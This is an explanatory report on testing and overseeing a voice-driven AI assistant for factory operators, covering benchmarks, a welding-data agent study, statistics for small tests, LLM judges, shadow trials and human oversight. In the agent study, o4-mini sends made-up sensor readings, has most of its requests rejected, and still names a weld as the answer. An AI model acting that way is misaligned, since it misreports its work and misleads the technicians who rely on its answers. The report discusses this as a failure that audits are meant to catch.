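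*New Report*, from the American standards institute NIST, distinguishes two often confused figures: benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on a test's exact questions, and generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the whole range of similar questions. A plant usually wants the generalized accuracy, because operators will ask questions that aren't in the test. Asking the same 50 questions ten times shows how consistent the answers are, but the plant has to write more questions to find out how well the assistant handles other faults.

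### Testing the parts and the whole

A plant needs to separately test the speech recogniser, the language model, the complete system, and the operator working with the system, because a good result for one doesn't guarantee a good result for the others.

A plant can test the recogniser by playing it recordings and comparing the transcripts with what people said. The score should count the codes and values that come out exactly right. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 workplace recordings by 85 speakers, containing 1,482 items such as identifiers and commands. The best system got 91.8% of the items exactly right. Each recording held about five items, and no system got every item right in more than 68.7% of the recordings. Word error rate was a poor guide to these results. Its rank correlation with the share of exact items was only −0.28, where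 −1 would mean that a lower word error rate always went with more exact items. The recogniser with the lowest word error rate may therefore not be the best at product numbers.

The plant can test the language model separately by typing in the correct question, which rules out mishearing as a cause of wrong advice. It can then test the complete system, from someone speaking into a headset to the reply. Suppose the recogniser gets 93% of product numbers right and the model answers 90% of correctly heard questions properly. If a misheard number always leads to wrong advice, the complete system is right about 84% of the time. In the τ-Voice benchmark, voice models completed far fewer tasks than a text model, which is another reason not to rely on typed tests alone.

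A plant can test the operator and system together by giving people a fault to fix and counting how often they fix it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a medical version of this test with 1,298 people and ten scenarios. Language models get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, but Nature Asia (2026) reports that participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Existing benchmarks and simulated users had not predicted these problems. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but even a better model can't take account of a symptom that nobody mentions unless it prompts the user for it.

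The tasks in such a test should vary in difficulty. Figliè and colleagues gave participants tasks ranging from finding the day in February when a factory used the most energy to choosing which cutting machine would benefit most from switching off automatically. Published tests with equipment operators tend to be much more limited. In *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025), three workers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated an assistant's answers to six prompts that the researchers had written.

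### Six models and a welding process

The most informative factory test so far comes from the University of Michigan and General Motors. In *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models answer questions about a batch of welds when they have to request the data themselves. An assistant on the filling line would have the same task if an operator asked which of the last eight canisters was the lightest.

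The process was ultrasonic welding, which joins metal parts by clamping them together and vibrating one against the other about 20,000 times a second. Battery makers use it to connect cells. Tool wear and dirty metal surfaces are hard to see on the factory floor, so two programs called classifiers check for them using four sensor signals from each weld. One labels the tool as new, worn or damaged, and the other labels the surface as clean, polished or contaminated.

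In July 2026, the researchers connected six models to these classifiers and gave them six questions. Five questions, such as "which is the first weld whose tool is not new?", concerned the same eight welds, and the sixth compared two welds. The models had to load the welds one at a time and request each one's values. A short script computed the correct answers from the same classifiers, and a model's final answer had to match exactly. Each model attempted each question three times. The researchers also rewrote three of the questions in nine ways each to see whether wording mattered.

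| Model | Original questions, correct out of 18 | Reworded questions, correct out of 81 | Average time per reworded question | Average cost per reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 80 | 24 seconds | $0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 80 | 41 seconds | $0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 | 72 | 39 seconds | $0.32 |
| o4-mini | 17 | 69 | 28 seconds | $0.05 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 58 | 26 seconds | $0.02 |
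| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 44 | 12 seconds | $0.05 |

All six models answered every question about a single weld correctly, so a test made up of only such lookups would have shown no difference between them.

The team then repeated the test and recorded every data request and the value it returned. They audited 72 attempts at the four questions where models had struggled most. Fifteen attempts failed, and in all of them the classifiers had returned the right values for the welds the model queried. In ten of the failures, the model never obtained the value that decided the answer. In four, it obtained the value but still named the wrong weld. In the last, it put invented data into its requests.

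In nine of the 15 failures, all by the two GPT-4.1 models, the model loaded all eight welds before requesting any values. The software remembered only the last weld loaded, so every value was for that weld, and the model then named the first weld on the list. In October, the researchers changed a setting so that GPT-4.1 could make only one request at a time. It then got all 60 attempts right, compared with 25 out of 60 under the old setting. The record of the model's requests pointed to a problem that one setting could fix, whereas a manager who saw only its score of 7 out of 18 would probably have replaced it.

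The record can also expose a problem that a good score hides. o4-mini scored 17 out of 18, but in the audited failure it sent made-up sensor readings to a function that takes no input. The software rejected seven of its eight requests with an error message, and the model named a weld anyway. It did much the same in its one failure on the original questions, and 87 of its requests on the reworded questions contained invented readings. The equivalent on the filling line would be an assistant that names the lightest canister after failing to load most of the weights.

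Some right answers may have been lucky. One question was how many of the eight welds had a low-confidence label. All six models correctly answered zero every time, but a model that read only the last weld would also have answered zero. A plant should choose questions that a model taking a shortcut would get wrong, for example by making sure the lightest canister is neither first nor last.

A perfect score in this study means that the model accurately reported what the classifiers found, including their mistakes. When tested on conditions left out of their training, the tool classifier was right 92.2% of the time and the surface classifier 56.8%. If errors on different welds are independent, the chance that all eight labels in a batch are right is about 52% for the tool and 1% for the surface. So a model could score 18 out of 18 and still send a technician to the wrong weld. To find such errors,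 a plant has to check the product physically, such as by cutting welds open or, for the filler, weighing canisters on a second scale.

The study covers one process and one software interface, and the models it tested are no longer the strongest available. Opus's nine errors on the reworded questions all came from one question in which five welds were almost exactly tied, so they are weak evidence of its general reliability. Ajenifujah and colleagues also point out that a short script can answer all six questions. For questions that operators ask every day, a plant would do better to run the script and have the model explain the result, much as Fu and Gabriel recommend for power plants. The model is more useful for questions that nobody has written a script to answer.

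### How many questions are enough?

Three of the models made no mistakes in 18 attempts, but this is weak evidence that they rarely make any. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent and representative of real use. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

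(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 18 trials, the bound is about 15%. A system that failed on 15% of questions would answer 18 without a mistake about one time in twenty. To show that the failure rate is under 1%, the plant needs 299 trials without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If there is one failure, it needs 473 trials. By the "rule of three", the upper bound after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions this as a rule of thumb in emergency medicine.

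The usual formula for error bars doesn't work here because it uses the variation between results. A perfect score has no variation, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends other methods for small tests, such as the Wilson interval, which still gives a sensible range when every answer is right.

Even the 15% upper bound is too low for the welding study, because the 18 attempts were six questions asked three times each. If a model always gets the same result on the same question, there are only six trials, and the upper bound is 39%. A plant would make the same mistake if it tested 300 rewordings of ten faults and counted them as 300 separate trials. The study's six questions also weren't a random sample of the questions technicians ask.

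This kind of test can't reliably detect rare dangerous errors. Suppose operators ask 100 questions a day and one answer in 10,000 could injure someone. The assistant would then give a dangerous answer about every 100 days, but a random set of 299 questions would have only a 3% chance of including one. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the plant would need almost 30,000 trials without a failure.

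The plant can learn more by deliberately testing dangerous situations. Suppose one question in 500 involves reaching into the machine. If the assistant gives no dangerous answers to 299 varied questions about reaching in, its failure rate on such questions is probably below 1%, so fewer than one in 50,000 of all questions would lead to a dangerous answer about reaching in. This calculation covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, and it depends on the estimate of how often they come up.

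Limits on use help protect against dangers nobody has thought of. The plant can have the assistant answer any question about guards or safety switches with a fixed instruction to stop the machine and call maintenance. This needs testing too, because the software might not recognise every such question. Keeping the assistant disconnected from the controls is more reliable, because then it can't restart the filler even if it mishears someone.

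### Deciding whether an answer is right

The welding questions had exact answers, but "why is it foaming?" doesn't have one, so the reply needs a judge. Researchers often use another language model as the judge because it is fast and cheap.

Singh, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) wrote 153 questions and reference answers about the safe use of a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm for *A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot*. Safety professionals and researchers reviewed the questions and answers. The paper reports results on the 60 robot questions for 24 versions of the chatbot, which combined two small OpenAI models, six ways of searching the documents, and either three or seven retrieved passages. A larger OpenAI model marked each reply right or wrong against the reference answer.

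The best version answered 52 of 60 questions correctly (86.66%) and took about ten seconds per answer. Averaged over the other settings, accuracy was 77% with the two best search methods and 50% with the worst, whereas retrieving seven passages instead of three made almost no difference. A plant could therefore gain more from comparing search methods than from retrieving more passages.

The 86.66% score is probably a little high, because Singh and colleagues used the same 60 questions to choose the best of 24 versions and to score it. With that many versions, some will do well partly by luck, and the runner-up got only two fewer questions right. The Wilson interval for 52 correct answers out of 60 runs from about 76% to 93%, and it doesn't account for the selection.

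Eleven experts then compared the two best versions on ten questions without knowing which was which. They preferred the winner in 45 of 110 comparisons and the runner-up in 29, and called the other 36 ties. Singh and colleagues take this as support for the automatic marking, but the support is limited because the experts chose the reply closer to the model answer, and the closer reply can still be wrong. No front-line operators took part, and the published results don't cover speech, although the chatbot could hold a spoken conversation.

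*FactoryLLM*, the test on robot manuals described earlier, did not use experts to mark the replies. Each question required information from two manuals, such as which port a side-mounted laser plugs into and which software setting handles its data. Two automatic methods checked whether the replies stuck to the retrieved passages. One gave the scores of around 0.9 out of 1, but the other, which checks each claim separately, gave the same models only 0.62 to 0.72. *FactoryLLM* treats the higher scores as confirmation that the system effectively prevents made-up answers. The lower scores make that hard to accept, especially as seven of the 30 questions scored below 0.50. Both methods would also give full marks to a reply that faithfully repeated an outdated page.

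Language models don't always judge technical material as experts do. In *PHMForge* (2026), industrial experts and Claude Sonnet 4.0 rated 30 test scenarios for qualities such as realism and difficulty. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.74 to 0.82 among the experts but 0.61 between the experts and the model. A plant should at least check a sample of automatic marks by hand, although rating scenarios isn't the same as marking answers and newer models may do better.

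Two experts should mark the important answers separately and then discuss any disagreements, because one expert's marking may be wrong. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), nine people answered 40 multiple-choice questions about what to do when industrial equipment shows a fault. They averaged 45%, and the best scored 67.5%. They didn't need certified expertise, so a plant's own technicians would probably do better on their own machines, but even they could make mistakes. At three minutes per answer, marking 300 answers takes each expert 15 hours.

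### A test programme for the filling line

The plant could begin by collecting questions from its shift logs, in the operators' own words. Logs are often incomplete, as they were in the Delft factories, so somebody should also spend a few shifts at the line writing down what people ask one another. A question set for the filler might look like this (the numbers are only an illustration):

| Type of question | Number | Correct response |
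|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, drawn at random from logs and notes | 300 | The answer the experts agreed on |
| Off-procedure reports, such as a cracked nozzle | 100 | Ask for clarification or pass the question to a person |
| Questions where an old instruction contradicts a newer one | 50 | The newer instruction |
| Questions where the only instruction is out of date | 50 | Decline to advise |
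| Questions where a wrong answer could injure someone or spoil a batch | 300 | The agreed safe response |

The test includes off-procedure reports because the models in DiagFlowBench often answered them with a real step that didn't apply. The ordinary questions also help catch an assistant that declines too often, since one that declined every question could get full marks on the off-procedure reports. The plant should keep about a third of the questions away from whoever adjusts the assistant and use them only for the final score, which avoids the problem with the safety chatbot's 86.66%. The plant should also decide beforehand what score is good enough for each type of question.

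Next, male and female operators from every shift, with various accents, should record some of the questions through the headsets they will use, with the line running. Some of them should speak as fast as they would during a stoppage. *LUMO (Lightweight Unified Multilingual Orchestrator)* offers a good method, which is to measure the noise with a sound level meter and repeat the same commands at each level. Its tests stopped at 75 decibels, so a louder plant needs to test above that level.

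A plant should keep test recordings with machine noise separate from those in which a colleague is also talking, because a single average can hide the difference in error rates. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) separated them when testing a system for recognising commands near an air conditioner. The system got less than 3% of characters wrong at most fan speeds, 5.14% at the highest speed, and 6.14% to 10.58% with other people's speech in the background. The average was 5.44%.

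After these tests, the plant can run a trial in which the assistant answers real questions but nobody sees or uses the answers. Hospitals call this shadow mode. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that shadow mode, unlike tests on old data, exposes the system to the actual mix of cases. A British hospital service described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* hid its AI's findings from radiologists, reviewed them afterwards and used the results to adjust the settings. Even medicine has no standard way of doing this, according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

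Shadow mode is harder to arrange in a factory than in a hospital. Hospitals take X-rays whether or not they have an AI system, but operators have no reason to ask an assistant questions if it won't reply. Operators could instead call a technician over the headset, as they might now, while the assistant silently processes the same question. They would have to agree to be recorded, which may be difficult where people already fear surveillance. Experts could then compare the assistant's answer with the technician's advice and with what stopped the foam.

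In this trial, nobody would answer the assistant's questions, such as "does it foam only at full speed?", so the experts couldn't tell whether it would have found the cause. People may also explain a fault more fully to a technician than to a machine. And since operators wouldn't hear the advice, the trial couldn't measure whether they would follow it when it was wrong. That needs a separate exercise, on a simulator or a stopped machine, in which the assistant gives deliberately wrong advice.

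The first real release should be small, perhaps only lookups on one line during the day shift, when an experienced colleague is nearby. If this goes well, the plant can add fault diagnosis and then the night shift. Alternating weeks with and without the assistant would give some idea of whether it shortens stoppages. Before starting, the plant should settle what data it may collect. Site rules at the two power plants that Fu and Gabriel describe stopped the researchers from exporting usage records to a central service, and they could not report whether operators responded any faster.

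### Checking live answers and retesting

Complaints from operators are useful but give a poor estimate of the error rate. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected experts' views at three NIST workshops for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. One participant warned that people tend to ignore automatic requests for feedback unless they are unhappy.

The plant should have experts check a random sample of answers as well as the ones operators report. At Bosch, experts checked only the answers users had flagged. If they had also checked 299 of the roughly 10,000 others at random and found no errors, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 100 of the remaining answers were wrong.

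For each sampled answer, experts need the recording, the transcript, the retrieved passages and every data request, so that they can tell a misheard code from an outdated page. They also need to check enough answers to notice a change in the error rate. If they check 50 a week and the rate rises from 2% to 6%, the expected number of errors goes from one to three, which could easily be chance. Over a month of 200 answers, it goes from four to twelve, which is much less likely to be chance. The plant should decide in advance what rate will trigger an investigation, and a single dangerous answer should trigger one immediately. It also has to give someone the authority to withdraw the assistant.

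Checking live answers may not reveal a change until after it has affected operators, so the plant should rerun its tests after every update it knows about. Some updates may happen without its knowledge. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran as written fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change in the version name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that provide models over the internet. All nine offered names for specific versions, but some also offered general names that automatically switch to a newer model. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times.

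A plant should therefore specify the model version by name wherever it can. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders verify that the model in service was the one in its published safety tests. Rerunning a few dozen test questions every week would be an easy precaution. A model that runs on the plant's own computers changes only when someone at the plant changes it.

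Changes at the plant, such as new documents or a reworded prompt, can also alter an assistant's behaviour without any visible change to the program (*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, 2026). *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends isolating each change when both the model and the prompt change, because otherwise nobody can tell which one caused a new error.

*RADE* (2026) suggests a simple way to compare two versions. The plant gives both the same questions and works out how often the type of response changes, for example from answering to abstaining:

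D = questions with a different type of response / all questions

Suppose the type of response changes on 12 of the 300 ordinary questions, so D is 4%. The new version declines nine questions that the old one answered and answers three that the old one declined. Experts should check those three first. Some differences may be random, since a model can respond differently to the same question twice. Running the old version twice shows how large a difference to expect by chance. D also doesn't count changes within the same type of response, such as a correct remedy for code 33 becoming a wrong one, so experts still have to mark the answers. *RADE* recommends adding fresh questions each time, because a fixed set can't cover new products and faults.

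When the plant modifies a machine, it has to update the test as well as the assistant. If mechanics fit new nozzles to the filler but nobody updates the expected answers, the test will score the old setting as correct and the new one as wrong.

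## Who should check, approve and stop what the assistant advises

Even a well-tested assistant will give some wrong advice, so a plant needs people who can stop that advice before it does damage. Oversight is the set of arrangements that lets them do so. It is effective only if the person responsible has four things:

- **Knowledge:** enough understanding of the machine and the assistant to recognise bad advice and know what to do instead.
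- **Time:** long enough to check before the advice takes effect.
- **Authority:** permission to reject the advice or stop the line, without punishment for the lost output.
- **A working means to intervene:** a control that really does stop the machine, restore the old setting or switch off the assistant.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out slightly different conditions for effective oversight: causal power (the means to change the outcome), epistemic access (the relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. Self-control includes staying attentive, which an exhausted operator may be unable to do. They say time pressure can undermine the other conditions.

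Fitting intentions are a useful addition for a factory because an operator whose manager judges them on output may know that the line should slow down and have the authority to slow it, yet leave it running. For the same reason, it's unwise to let the person with the production target be the only one who approves a higher speed.

The person who checks an assistant's advice needs the knowledge, time and authority to reject it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three groups. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. People in that position may also feel less involved in the result. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without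 a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash.

Reviewing records afterwards can prevent the next mistake and reveal patterns that nobody would notice from a single answer, but it comes too late to prevent the first mistake. If an engineer reads last night's answers at nine in the morning and finds a bad one about line speed, the batch is already in the warehouse. A plant that relies on review alone therefore accepts that it will find some errors only after they have affected a batch.

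### Matching the check to the possible harm

Checking every answer equally would make the assistant useless for simple questions and leave too little attention for dangerous ones. How much checking a request needs depends mainly on how bad the result could be and whether anyone could undo it. For the filler, a plant might sort requests like this:

| Request | Example | If the advice is wrong | Check before acting |
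|---|---|---|---|
| Read out an instruction | "What does code 33 mean?" | Usually a few lost minutes | The operator compares the answer with the source on a screen |
| Suggest an inspection | "See whether the nozzle is below the surface" | Little harm, if the operator only looks | The operator makes sure that looking doesn't require opening a guard |
| Change a setting within approved limits | Raise the speed from 100 to 110 canisters a minute | Some spoiled product | The operator decides, notes the old setting and checks the product straight afterwards |
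| Change a setting beyond those limits | Raise the speed to 130 | A spoiled batch or a damaged machine | The process engineer approves it first, and the machine refuses it until then |
| Anything touching guards, interlocks or the isolation of energy | "Can I reach in while it's paused?" | An injury that nobody can undo | The assistant gives only a fixed instruction to stop and call an authorised person, who follows the written procedure |

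An interlock is a device that stops the machine, or keeps it from starting, when someone opens a guard. Isolating energy means cutting off and locking out the electricity, compressed air and anything else that could move the machine during a repair.

The right row depends on what the operator will do. "How do I clear the nozzle?" sounds like a lookup, but it belongs in the last row if the answer involves reaching behind a guard. A setting that is easy to reverse can still have irreversible effects, such as canisters that went out underfilled before the operator turned the speed back down.

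Plants can handle the fourth row without a new approval process. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American cybersecurity agency and its partners, suggests feeding an AI system's recommendations into a site's existing change-management process. If an engineer's proposal to raise the speed needs a signature, the assistant's proposal should need the same one.

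### A suggestion to run the foaming line faster

Suppose the line is filling product 7508226 at 100 canisters a minute, and the plant has approved speeds from 90 to 120. The assistant suggests 110 because recent canisters are well above the minimum weight and the line has run this product faster before. Both reasons are true, but the filler is foaming, and running faster may well make more foam.

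The suggestion is within the approved limits, but the plant approved those limits for a filler that is working normally. The limits need a condition, such as "no increase while a fault is active". Software can enforce this condition while the filler shows code 33. If the filler has no foam sensor and shows no code, only the operator can apply it.

Suppose the foam has gone and the assistant repeats its suggestion. An experienced operator can reasonably try it, weigh some canisters and go back to 100 if they are light. If the first reliable weights take three minutes to get, the operator has to set aside about 330 canisters until the result is clear. A novice may not know what weight is too low. A written rule, such as "go back to 100 if two canisters in a row are below this weight", gives the novice part of that knowledge.

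A suggestion to run at 130 canisters a minute is harder to decide on, particularly at two in the morning when the process engineer doesn't arrive until six. Waiting at the permitted maximum of 120 means making 10 fewer canisters a minute for four hours, or 2,400 fewer in total. But if the higher speed ruins everything the line makes before six, the plant loses the 28,800 good canisters it would have made at 120. Counting only canisters, the higher speed is worth the risk if the chance of ruin is less than 2,400 / (2,400 + 28,800), or one in 13. Wasted ingredients and disposal costs make it less attractive.

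The answer changes if the operator can detect the problem quickly. With a reliable check after ten minutes, a failed trial would mean losing only about 1,200 good canisters, and by the same reasoning the trial would be worthwhile even if it were slightly more likely to fail than succeed. This is a good reason for engineers to widen the limits in advance wherever a quick check exists, but it doesn't justify an operator exceeding them at night, because a limit may also protect against faults that a scale can't detect, such as a cap that leaks a week later.

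### When speech can trigger action

In these examples, an operator has to act on the advice before it affects the machine. *A LLM-based voice user interface for voice dialogues* (Mukherjee, Karande and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice interface that removes this step for a computer-controlled milling machine. It comes from a German project whose partners include the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The operator says "Hey CNC" and then gives a command, such as loading a certain file and starting to mill with tool 1. The system converts the speech to text, identifies the command, asks for any missing details and sends the machine a structured instruction. The prototype covers four operations (start, stop, pause and resume), and the team tried it only on a virtual copy of the machine.

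Asking for missing details helps when the recogniser drops a word, but not when it gets a word wrong. If the operator says "tool one" and the system transcribes "tool nine", no detail is missing. An operator who only received advice could notice the wrong tool before acting, but when the assistant controls the machine, the spindle may already be turning. CISA advises caution with AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The interface could restore the operator's check by displaying the file and tool and waiting for a button press at the machine.

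Start and stop commands also need different treatment. A mistaken stop wastes some time and perhaps ruins a part, whereas a mistaken start could injure someone whose hand is in the machine. It therefore makes sense for the system to act on anything that sounds like "stop" but to require confirmation of "start" and "resume". A spoken stop still can't replace the emergency button. Mukherjee and colleagues list delay and factory noise among the unsolved problems, and someone whose sleeve is trapped shouldn't have to say a wake phrase such as "Hey CNC" before the machine will accept a stop command.

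The published results don't show how often the system would start the machine by mistake. The five language models tested on recognising commands scored between 0.66 and 0.91 out of 1. The test used about ten sentences in German and about ten in English, and the scores measure similarity in meaning rather than the share of commands recognised correctly.

EBuddy, the headset system for preparing turbine repairs, restricts spoken commands much more tightly. Banfi and colleagues built it as a finite-state machine, a list of the stages a job can be in and the commands permitted at each. At one stage, for example, the operator can only move on to the next stage or go back. A few general commands, such as opening the help pages, work at any time. A misheard command can trigger the wrong step only if that step is permitted then, and no language model writes the instruction.

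Much of the oversight in EBuddy happens before anyone speaks to it, when experts write the workflow, set the safety limits and decide what should happen after an error. Beginners mostly confirm the proposed steps, intermediate users adjust a few values, and only advanced users change the workflow. This arrangement is a sensible way to supply knowledge that beginners lack.

Setting up the system takes a lot of expert time. In the pilot, users' total time fell from 868 minutes to 320, but the expert's fell only from 868 to 800, because setup took 770 minutes. The expert should save more time as more people use the same workflow, but a plant with more than a hundred products might have to repeat some of the preparation many times.

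EBuddy's autopilot, which lets a user hand the whole workflow to the software, is more questionable. Banfi and colleagues consider it desirable both for experts who have perfected the workflow and for beginners who want to learn by watching. A beginner may have plenty of time and a good stop button but doesn't yet know when to press it, so using autopilot seems fine with an instructor present but unwise alone. The software tracks the stage of the job but not whether someone is standing too close to the robot, so guards and interlocks have to work regardless of what anyone says into the headset.

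### How much should a plant let the assistant answer?

The best argument for giving every operator an assistant is that operators make decisions all night whether or not they have one. The assistant's answers are imperfect, but without them operators often have to guess, and those working alone lose the most when access is restricted. Holmes defends a version of broad access in which the technology finds and organises information, while a qualified person interprets it and remains responsible for consequential choices. He also wants workers to have the authority to challenge the tool. Restricting access too far could push operators towards the chatbots on their own phones, which have no information about the plant.

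The person on the night shift may have started only three weeks ago and may not yet be "qualified". Holmes himself warns against mistaking access to information for competence, and calls for supervised practice. Operators often miss wrong advice even when they check it. An assistant can also repeat the same mistake on every shift, while a colleague's bad guess usually affects only one shift.

**Approved material and expert escalation.** Under the second approach, the assistant answers only from approved material and passes everything else to an expert. This lets competent people do most of the checking in advance, not while a line is stopped, and novices don't have to judge whether an unusual idea is good or dangerous. Approved documents can still be outdated or not fit the fault, but someone is responsible for correcting them.

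Referring questions to an engineer causes delays. If operators ask 40 questions a night and the assistant passes six to an on-call engineer who takes 15 minutes over each, operators wait a total of 90 minutes a night, though not always with the line stopped. An engineer woken six times a night may also start approving things half asleep. If nobody is on call, operators have to wait until morning, and many will try something before then. A plant that chooses this approach should pay for night cover, perhaps shared with other sites, or agree in advance what to do when nobody answers, such as running at the last approved speed or stopping.

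**No language models in safety decisions.** This position has the most official support. In the CISA guidance of 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries (the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) say that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions ...". OT, or operational technology, means systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies' reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators plausible but false information.

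The agencies' guidance is voluntary and addresses owners and operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power systems, so it may well not cover a detergent factory. "Safety" means physical safety, not product quality. The guidance also describes useful roles for AI, including recommendations that support operators' decisions. The agencies therefore don't tell a plant to stop language models from explaining code 33 or advising on line speed, unless the speed could hurt someone.

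It is less clear when an assistant "makes" a decision. If an operator asks whether it's safe to reach in, hears "yes" and reaches in, the operator formally made the decision, but the answer largely determined it. EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, its owner should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. By that standard, a plant can't satisfy the agencies' advice just by adding "the operator remains responsible" to the prompt.

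Medicine manufacturers are also arguing over where language models may be used. A draft annex to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) states that large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications", PharmTech (2026) reports. They may still be used for non-critical work under qualified staff. In February, industry representatives asked to be able to use them in critical applications under a robust, risk-based framework, according to meeting notes from the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many respondents to the consultation objected to banning a technology by name and preferred to judge each use by its purpose and how critical it is. At the time, the agency was reassessing the exclusion and planning a summer workshop, according to the same source.

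The objection is partly right, because a ban on a named technology can stay in force after the weaknesses that justified it are gone. A ban on safety decisions may also stop the line for an hour while a technician drives in. But for guards and isolation, the plant already has interlocks, written procedures and trained people, so it loses little by excluding the assistant. It would lose more by excluding the assistant from work on a puzzling fault that endangers no one, where it may be the only help available. It makes most sense to allow broad access for the first two rows of the table, limit the assistant to approved material for changes to settings, and exclude it from the last row.

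### Approving documents and operators' tips

Whoever would approve a change without an assistant should also approve the document that describes it. This is usually the process engineer for speeds and temperatures, maintenance for repairs, the quality department for weights and batch release, and the safety officer for anything involving guards. The IT department can load the files but can't judge their content. Each instruction needs a named owner, a list of the machines and products it covers, and a date for the next review. When mechanics fit new nozzles, updating the instruction should be part of the job.

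Operators' tips contain knowledge that no manual has, such as which products foam at high speed, but they can also contain dangerous shortcuts, such as taping down a guard switch. An assistant that repeats one of these shortcuts in a calm voice makes it sound like company policy.

A plant could keep new tips out of the assistant until two people have checked them. An experienced operator who didn't write the tip would judge whether it works, trying it only within approved limits, and the relevant engineer would then decide where it applies. Holmes argues that manufacturers should give senior employees time to explain exceptions and review the material that newer colleagues will use. Checking 30 tips a month would take 20 hours if both reviewers spent 20 minutes on each tip. If nobody has those hours, the tips will pile up or people will approve them unread. Reviewers should also tell the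 author why they rejected a tip, or the author may not send another.

### Suspending the assistant and reporting near misses

EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a formal "stop-the-line" authority that lets operators, without risk of reprisal, halt an entire system when they suspect a systemic problem. EDPS wrote it for EU institutions whose systems affect individuals, but the idea also suits a factory. Any operator should be free to ignore the assistant, and to stop the line if its advice may already have caused harm. The shift leader should be able to switch off the assistant for one line, and a named manager should be able to switch it off for the whole plant.

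The assistant should be easy to switch off, because the shift leader may need to act on a suspicion at three in the morning. Restarting it should be harder and require approval from someone who understands what caused the problem. It also helps if the plant can suspend one function at a time, because operators may still need to look up fault codes after a bad speed recommendation.

The supplier may learn of a problem before the plant does. CISA recommends that AI vendors disclose any sign that their product can give improper advice, and that customers negotiate control over switching AI features on and off. A plant with both terms in its contract may be able to suspend a faulty function before it misleads anyone on the line.

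A near miss is a mistake that could have caused harm but didn't, either because somebody caught it or by luck. If the assistant tells an operator to lower a cracked nozzle and the operator refuses, no harm is done, but a less experienced colleague might obey next week. Reporting a near miss should take seconds, for example with a button that saves the question, the answer and the source passage. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report after overriding a system may not override it, even when they should. A long form would therefore discourage operators from rejecting bad advice.

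The EDPS recommends looking for the root cause of each failure rather than someone to blame, and using the lessons in training. Someone also has to tell the operator what happened to their report. Frequent near misses are a reason to withdraw the assistant rather than ask operators to be more vigilant. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly shouldn't be in production until someone has fixed it.

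When the assistant stops working, the plant needs current instructions on paper or on an offline device, a telephone number that someone answers, and operators who have practised working without it. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, and recommends fallbacks to conventional automation or manual operation.

If the shift leader discovers at four o'clock that the assistant has been reading out an old speed limit since midnight, someone has to switch it off, then find out who followed the advice, restore the settings and hold the affected canisters. The later steps are possible only if the records include the time, the question, the answer and the resulting change. CISA also recommends logging the AI under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell its actions from a person's.

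### Voice records and the monitoring of workers

An investigator needs the recording to find out whether the assistant misheard "thirty-three". It can also show who asked, how often that person needed help and what a colleague in the background said about the manager. Operators in the Delft project already feared surveillance, and people will ask fewer questions if they expect those questions to count against them.

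Some designs go further than review requires. Mukherjee and colleagues propose that their interface also detect the speaker's general emotion, which could help identify malicious intent. Even if the motive is good, the machine would then assess the mood of everyone who uses it.

In Germany, an employer can't settle this alone if the workforce has a works council, an elected body that represents employees. Under the Works Constitution Act, the council has a say when an employer introduces or uses technical devices "designed to monitor" employees' behavior or performance, in the law firm Luther's translation. The courts read "designed" broadly. According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, the equipment only has to be suitable for monitoring. A plant therefore can't avoid the rule by saying it only wants to correct transcripts.

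The Federal Labour Court has also ruled on a company's headset system, which a local works council wanted to ban, according to the personnel association SHRM. The court treated the system as subject to co-determination, even though the employer couldn't link the use of a headset to an individual. The local council still lost, because the matter belonged to the general works council, which represents employees across the company's sites. A manufacturer that wants the same assistant in several plants should therefore find out early which council it has to negotiate with.

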